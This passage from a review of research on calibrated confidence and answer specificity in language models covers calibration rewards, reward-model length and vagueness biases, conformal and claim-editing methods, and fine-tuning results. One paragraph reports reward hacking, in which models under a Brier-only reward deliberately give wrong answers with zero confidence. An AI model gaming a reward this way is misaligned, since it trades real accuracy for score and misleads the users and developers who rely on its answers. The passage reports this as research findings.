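For any answer, the best confidence to state is therefore p, the true chance of being right. With honest confidence the reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both points and show that they also hold for other bounded scoring rules that reward honest probabilities.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To make some answers uncertain, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They rewarded a second copy of the model only for correctness, which a program judged by exact match. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The new tasks are six other question sets.

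| Version of the model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA and raised it on the new tasks, probably because the model became more confident everywhere but more accurate only on the kind of question it had trained on. If the model was overconfident throughout, the figures imply that its average confidence rose from about 93 per cent before training to nearly 100 per cent afterwards on both kinds of task. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

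Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. On new tasks, calibration error rose from 0.45 to 0.49 with the correctness reward and fell to 0.25 with RLCR.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the copy trained only for correctness never had to state its confidence until the test. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its error on new tasks from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the original model's. RLCR without this analysis still did much better, at 0.26, so most of its advantage came from the reward. But the RLCR model was still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

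*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which every copy stated its confidence during training and only the reward differed. Copies rewarded for correctness alone were generally the most overconfident. That reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it neither encourages nor corrects overconfidence.

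Calibration rewards can create a new problem by favouring deliberate errors. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained models this way, the models' accuracy fell almost to zero. Doubling the weight of the Brier term in RLCR is enough to give a deliberate error a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of being right is below one half. With that reward, a model's accuracy on the hardest questions in one set fell to 10 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the correctness reward.

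Overconfidence can also come from the training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments with a reward that favours honest probabilities. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy hardly changed. They show that the division makes extreme predictions look better than they are, and that this effect grows as the model's predictions become more extreme.

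Tan and colleagues left this division out, so it can't explain their result. It can't explain all the errors in the image experiment either, because the strict reward still raised errors with Dr. GRPO, which Bereket and Leskovec note also omits the division. But it could make guessing worse. When one attempt in ten earns 1, that attempt scores 0.9 above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.3 gives 3. When half of the attempts succeed, the same calculation gives each success only 1. A rare lucky guess therefore gets three times the weight of a success that happens half the time, compared with 1.8 times without the division.

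### A calibrated guess is still a guess

A model with well-calibrated confidence can still choose the wrong level of detail. Under RLCR, the model with a 15 per cent chance of getting the day right has an expected reward of 0.15², or about 0.02, if it names the day and states its confidence honestly. If the reference is a full date, exact match marks "1958" wrong, so answering with only the year earns at most 0. The response with the highest expected reward is therefore "22 March 1958, confidence 15 per cent". This is more honest than the bare date, but it omits that the year is 90 per cent likely to be right and that the doubt concerns the day and month.

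Counting every true answer as correct would again favour vague answers, because the expected reward would be 0.81 for giving the year and 0.94 for giving the decade. A calibration reward must therefore also give less credit for coarser answers.

Suppose a correct answer earned w instead of 1, and the Brier term stayed the same. With honest confidence, the expected reward would be p(w + p − 1). Using Ellinger and Groh's information gain as w gives 0.40 for the year, 0.32 for the decade and 0.02 for the day, so the year is the best answer. But the expected reward is negative whenever w is less than 1 − p, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score better. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

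Training a model to abstain has the same gap. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sample ten answers to each question and group those that entail each other. They reward the model for saying "sure" if its answer belongs to a group of at least five, and "unsure" otherwise. Ten different days in 1958 would form ten groups, so the model would learn to say "unsure" after each date. An and Xu treat that as an abstention, which discards the year even though all ten answers agree on it.

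### What raters and reward models prefer

Developers also train models on people's ratings, usually with a reward model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Those ratings might favour detail too, as the answers to Yaniv and Foster's question about the United Nations suggest.

The best-documented preference is for length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that most of the improvement in reward during such training came from longer responses, and that even a reward based only on length reproduced most of the benefits. They traced the problem to reward models, which easily pick up a bias towards length from the ratings. But a more precise answer need not be much longer. "22 March 1958" is only two words longer than "1958", so the bias matters more in a biography, where every extra sentence could add an unsupported claim.

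Part of the preference may be reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough explanations, which tend to be longer, above brief, vague ones. But raters can't always tell which details are true. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. Language models used as judges can make a similar mistake. In an example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, correcting a factual error in a detailed response raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

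A controlled experiment found a preference in the other direction, towards vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses, exaggerating one feature at a time, including vagueness, and keeping the rest as similar as possible. A vague response made many broad claims, such as "supports health", where the original made a few specific ones. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the study compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models. The reward models disagreed with the people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, and chose the vague version more often than people did. Three large language models acting as judges also favoured vague responses more than people did.

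Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters penalise them less. A preference for covering many points could also explain why reward models give high scores to both long responses and vague ones. Either way, reward models don't always score more detailed responses higher. But the test's questions were about language-processing research, and the vague responses differed from the originals in more than specificity. The experiment doesn't show whether a reward model or a person would rate "born on 22 March 1958" above "born in 1958" without access to the true date.

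Reward models may be especially unreliable on obscure subjects, where a model is most likely to invent details. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared predicted rewards with the rewards that responses deserved for their true and false facts. As the subjects became less familiar, a standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward, but a version trained to be conservative about unfamiliar material did not. A standard reward model could therefore give a high reward to an invented birthday for a little-known person, even if neither the raters nor the developers meant to reward precision.

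## Methods for answering at the level a model can support

Prompts that ask for a broader answer when the details are uncertain have worked for some models and barely changed others. Researchers have therefore tried editing answers after the model produces them, and training models to give suitably broad answers directly. One editing method, DRAG, merges several sampled answers into the most specific answer they all support. Newer editing methods also let the user choose how often the result may be wrong.

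### Widening an answer until it is right often enough

The method that Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, propose works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question 100 times.
2. A language model lists the distinct answers, and a program counts how many of the 100 replies match each one.
3. The most common answer forms the first set. A language model then adds the most similar remaining answers, a few at a time, to make larger and larger sets. If the most common reply to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016, even if 2016 was a more frequent reply.
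4. For each set, GPT-4o writes one claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the others. If a set for the largest American city contains Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago, the claim might be that it is "a coastal city".
5. The user gets the narrowest claim that covers a required number of the 100 replies.

The required number, λ, is the same for every question. To choose it, Jiang and colleagues use calibration questions, whose answers are known, and a statistical procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For each possible λ, the procedure assumes that the error rate is too high, and it approves λ only if the results on the calibration questions would then be very unlikely. The guarantee is

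P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where R(λ) is the error rate on new questions, ε is the highest error rate the user will accept, and α is the accepted risk of approving a λ that exceeds it.

The error rate on the calibration questions must therefore be below ε by some margin. Under the simplest bound of this kind, approving a single λ with α = 0.05 requires a margin of 2.6 percentage points with 2,163 calibration questions (half of SimpleQA) and 12 points with 100. Testing many values of λ at once requires a wider margin.

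The procedure still works if a larger λ sometimes produces more errors. This matters because GPT-4o's broader claims don't always follow from its narrower ones. When a human annotator judged which answers each of 53 claims covered, about a fifth of the answers they chose were outside the intended set.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, so a λ calibrated on trivia may fail on medical questions. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate. If questions about famous and obscure people were equally common, a model could meet a 10 per cent limit while making no errors about famous people and being wrong about obscure people 20 per cent of the time.

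The guarantee also depends on what counts as correct. SimpleQA's grader gives no credit for less specific answers, so Jiang and colleagues rewrote its instructions to accept any relevant answer consistent with the reference. The earlier method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) similarly counts a claim as correct if it follows from a reference text. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) objects that such criteria can accept incomplete or misleading answers. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that an answer is useful.

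The limits that Jiang and colleagues tested on SimpleQA were also loose. The model, Llama 3 8B, could answer few of the questions correctly. The values of ε ran from 55 to 95 per cent, so even the strictest limit allowed more than half of the answers to be wrong.

Within those limits, the method worked as intended. Accuracy on new questions was just above the guaranteed minimum, and it rose as the claims became broader. For example, when the question was where the singer Pepi Litman was born, "Kiev" and "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" were both wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center in Ukraine" was right.

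With broad enough claims, the small model was more accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2 per cent on SimpleQA. But the small model got credit for less specific answers, and GPT-4o wrote the small model's broader claims, so GPT-4o's knowledge may have helped.

The method also improved accuracy more than abstention did, especially on SimpleQA. The comparison matched a model that declined, say, 40 per cent of the questions with claims that covered 40 per cent of the sampled replies on average. It isn't clear that the two approaches lose the same amount of information at these settings.

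To measure that loss, Jiang and colleagues estimated how surprising each claim would be to someone who knew only the question. This estimate fell steadily as λ rose, so the method removes detail gradually. Llama did worse when simply told to rewrite an answer until it reached a given confidence. It tended to jump straight to words such as "someone" or "something".

Because sampling 100 replies is expensive, they also trained Llama to do the rewriting in one step, using 3,770 examples from the full method. The trained rewriter made claims in biographies more accurate as the requested confidence rose. It kept the founding date of the United States at every level shown, but treated "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" as follows:

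| Requested confidence | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Guess | born on May 8, 1994 |
| Somewhat confident | born in the year 1994 |
| Confident | born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate |

The last version is useless. The original date doesn't imply it, so it isn't even a coarser answer. A model that doubted 1994 could have said "the 1990s".

### Editing a long text claim by claim

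In a biography, a model may be sure of some claims and unsure of others. Mohri and Hashimoto's method deletes the doubtful ones. Selective Abstraction, the method of Goren and colleagues, replaces them with broader claims where it can:

1. The model writes a response.
2. It splits the response into short claims, each with one piece of information.
3. It rates its confidence in every claim. If a rating is below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of broader versions that ends with no claim at all. It rates these too and keeps the most specific one above the threshold.
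4. It combines the selected claims into a new text.

The broader versions don't need a ready-made hierarchy such as day, month and year. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. Goren and colleagues point out that removing "very first" would have made the claim true.

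Raising the threshold reduces risk (the share of claims that are wrong or unsupported) and coverage (the share of the original information that remains). The area under a graph of risk against coverage summarises this trade-off, and a smaller area is better. The table compares deleting doubtful claims with replacing them, for 183 biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Areas are multiplied by 100.

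| Model | Biographies: delete | Biographies: replace | Reduction | Other subjects: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Average | 47.2 | 38.5 | 20.7% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.2's 35.6 per cent reduction is the largest of the ten, partly because the model made few errors to begin with. In absolute terms, gpt-oss-120b's area fell almost four times as much.

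Simpler rewriting methods came closer to Selective Abstraction. When the model revised each doubtful claim freely, without a series of broader versions, Selective Abstraction's average advantage was 7 per cent on biographies and 8 per cent on other subjects. On the other subjects, GPT-5.2 did just as well when told to revise its whole text by removing or broadening uncertain claims. DRAG, adapted to long texts with five samples, did much worse, with risk 16 points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on the other subjects at equal coverage.

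Goren and colleagues also choose the threshold from calibration prompts, to meet a target risk with high probability. In 500 trials on each set of prompts, the average risk was close to the target, with some variation between trials. The method leaves claims unchanged when the model rates them as certain, even if they are false.

### Keep, broaden or omit

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, apply a similar method to agents, which are systems that search for evidence and use other software before answering. Each claim has just one broader version. A separate scorer judges how well the evidence supports each version, and the program keeps the claim, broadens it or omits it. A supported claim earns 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its broader form. An omission earns 0, and an unsupported claim loses 1.

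On 2,280 prompts answered by GPT-5.4, broadening some doubtful claims and deleting others raised the average score from 0.846 to 0.913. Deletion alone raised it to 0.902, so most of the gain came from removing errors. The reported totals imply that the program broadened only about 260 of the 11,705 claims and deleted 620.

Better judgment about the evidence would have made little difference. A perfect selector would have broadened about 250 claims and omitted about 650, so fewer than three in ten unsupported claims had a broader version that the evidence supported. A longer series of broader versions, like Goren and colleagues', might have supplied a supported version for more of them.

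Huang and colleagues chose their thresholds to keep unsupported claims below 10 per cent. They don't call this a full guarantee, because they used the same data to compare thresholds and to check the limit. The unedited answers were already below the limit, at 7.7 per cent.

They also warn that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommend reporting how much detail remains alongside how many claims are supported. This shows when an editor has made a detailed draft vague, but not when the draft was vague from the start, because an unedited draft counts as keeping all of its detail. Goren and colleagues' coverage measure has the same weakness. Comparing two systems fairly requires measuring how much information each response gives the reader, not just how much of its own draft it keeps.

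### Training on what twenty replies share

Ellinger and Groh train a model to give the broader answer itself, so that it needs only one reply when someone asks a question. For births and deaths, they prepare the training answers as follows:

1. As in their test of agreement, a program finds the most detailed value that at least 16 of the model's 20 replies support.
2. The program rewrites the model's own replies to state only that value, and keeps their wording where possible.
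3. If at least 16 replies contain a usable date or place but no value has enough support, the training answer is "I don't know".

The target has to be a value that 16 replies share, so a single lucky guess can't set it, whereas one can with SpeciaRL's dynamic reward. But the program never checks whether the shared value is true.

A small second set of training answers, with 5 per cent of the weight, covers questions such as who founded a company. For each question, Ellinger and Groh start from correct answers at several levels of detail and test whether the model gives each one a higher probability than 20 alternatives, under three wordings of the question. They train the model on the most detailed answer that passes, provided every broader one passes too.

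They compared the trained models with a simple method that cuts every answer to one fixed level of detail, such as the year. They chose the level that scored best on the test questions, an advantage a real user wouldn't have. The scores below give credit for information and deduct a point for each error, so a model that never answers scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Subject | Original | DRAG | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned |
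|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Places | −34.1 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | −12.0 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Places | −19.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
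| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Fine-tuning beat the best fixed level for the three smaller models on both subjects. Of those six leads, only Ministral's on dates and LFM's and Qwen's on places are too large to put down to chance in the choice of test questions. LFM's lead on dates is only 0.1, and both scores are barely better than never answering. Each result also comes from a single training run.

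Part of the improvement came from abstaining. The published scores imply that Ministral named a wrong place on 56 per cent of questions before training. After training, it was wrong on 6 per cent, right on 32 per cent and gave no answer to about 62 per cent. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of abstaining from that of giving broader answers.

In a further test with LFM, they trained a copy on its own single answers, rewritten in the same way but without looking for agreement. Its score on dates fell slightly, from −73.5 to −75.6, while a copy trained on shared values reached 3.5. Rewriting alone didn't help. But 367 of the 2,045 training answers based on agreement were "I don't know", and none of the single answers were, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of broader answers either.

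### A larger model that stopped abstaining

Cutting Gemma's dates to the year worked better than training the model, probably because its 20 replies often agreed on a wrong full date. Its training answers then included the false day, which cutting to the year would have removed. Gemma's replies also rarely varied enough to produce an "I don't know", which made up only 2 per cent of its training answers on dates and places, compared with 22 per cent of LFM's.

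The damage was worse on kinds of question that the training had left out, which asked about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. Here an answer counts as correct at any level of detail:

| Model | Correct: before | Correct: after | Wrong: before | Wrong: after | Abstained: before | Abstained: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 6.8% | 38.3% | 92.8% | 48.5% | 0.4% | 13.2% |
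| Ministral 3 3B | 11.6% | 36.3% | 88.4% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.3% | 52.8% | 79.2% | 44.2% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4% | 36.2% | 23.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 2.8% |

Before training, the smaller models almost always answered, usually wrongly, so training them to be less specific reduced their errors. Gemma had declined half of the questions, but training taught it to answer nearly all of them, and its errors more than doubled. Its original response was better than the trained one in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these the trained model answered wrongly where the original had abstained.

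The same method can therefore help a model that never abstains and harm one that already does. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring agreement from only 16 of 20 replies may have made Gemma more likely to answer, but they did not retrain it with a stricter rule.

Some of the new correct answers were informative. For example, LFM originally named Jean Racine as the author of Voltaire's *Henriade*, but after training it correctly answered "a French author". However, on 19 per cent of the questions, Qwen's answer after training was correct but no more detailed than a fixed reply such as "written by an author".

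On all three sets of questions outside dates and places, all four trained models were more likely to broaden an answer when the original model had been less confident in it. The odds of broadening were between 1.3 and 11.3 times as high for the least confident quarter of answers as for the most confident quarter, as judged by a language model. The link was weakest on questions about common misconceptions, where it was no longer clear for some models after allowing for how detailed the original answers were.

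Confidence is a poor guide when a model has learned something false. Gemma's replies about Harold Urey all gave the same wrong year of birth. Training removed the day and month, which varied between replies, but kept the wrong year. This may make the error more convincing, because a reader could take the missing day and month as a sign of care.

### How a strict benchmark would score these models

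A developer might reject such a model for its benchmark results. Ellinger and Groh also calculated scores that give credit for coarser answers but deduct nothing for errors. On places, all four trained models then did worse than the originals:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 43.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2 | 30.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.0 | 55.5 |

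Strict matching would lower the trained models' scores further, because a correct country would score 0 when the reference is a city. Replacing a wrong city with the right country would not change the score, but a trained model would lose points on questions where the original model would have named the right city and the trained one gives only the country or declines.

Editing methods avoid this problem more easily, because a developer can switch them off for a test that rewards only full detail. Ellinger and Groh did not test whether a trained model would also give more detail if the prompt explained the scoring, but it might, much as GPT-5-mini guessed more when told that only correct answers would count.

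### Letting the user set the error rate

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to meet a requested level of accuracy, such as 90 per cent. They call the task Factuality-Controlled Generation. To make training examples, they have Mistral-7B write a biography and GPT-4 split it into separate facts. They then delete the facts Mistral-7B is least confident in until enough of the rest are correct, so the training teaches the model to leave facts out rather than state them more broadly.

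The table shows how often biographies of 183 new people met the target:

| Share of facts that must be correct | Original model | Target added to the prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Training helped most at the strictest setting, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed every target. The control is also unreliable. A biography with no errors meets the 90 per cent target, so a user who wants 90 per cent would do better to ask for 100.

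### Training for more detail

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses the opposite concern, that models often give a vague answer when they know a more specific one. Its training has two stages. The model first answers a question that has several stored answers, ordered by detail. If its answer is correct but not the most detailed, it trains on the next more detailed one. If its answer is wrong, it trains on "I don't know".

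In the second stage, a correct answer at level j scores 1/√j, where level 1 is the most detailed. An abstention scores 0, and an error scores −1. Correct answers at the first four levels therefore score 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50.

The first stage can teach the model to give unsupported detail. A model that answers "1958" also trains on the month, even if it had no information about the month. Ellinger and Groh avoid this for dates and places by training only on values the model already produces.

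The reward in the second stage, by contrast, can favour vaguer answers. Take the model with a 15 per cent chance of getting the day right, 90 per cent for the year and 97 per cent for the decade. If the levels are day, month, year and decade, the expected rewards are −0.70 for the day, 0.42 for the year and 0.46 for the decade. The decade has the highest expected reward because credit falls slowly from one level to the next.

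In tests on Yona and colleagues' dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 74.8 per cent, and its informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 46.5 to about 20 per cent of questions, but it abstained on about a third, and its correct answers fell from 53.5 to 47.2 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a copy only on the most detailed answers, with no examples of abstaining. This didn't increase errors on TriviaQA, where the copy got 54.7 per cent right. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 38.5 to 37.1 per cent. So training on detailed answers doesn't always make a model much less accurate, though two thirds of the training questions asked for lists, where more detail meant naming more items.

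Cohen and colleagues then examined 200 errors that models made after the full training. In 84 per cent of these cases, the original model had also been wrong, and in 3 per cent the grader had missed an abstention. In the other 13 per cent, the trained model's answers were much longer than the original's. They suspect that the model had learned to treat length as a sign of information.
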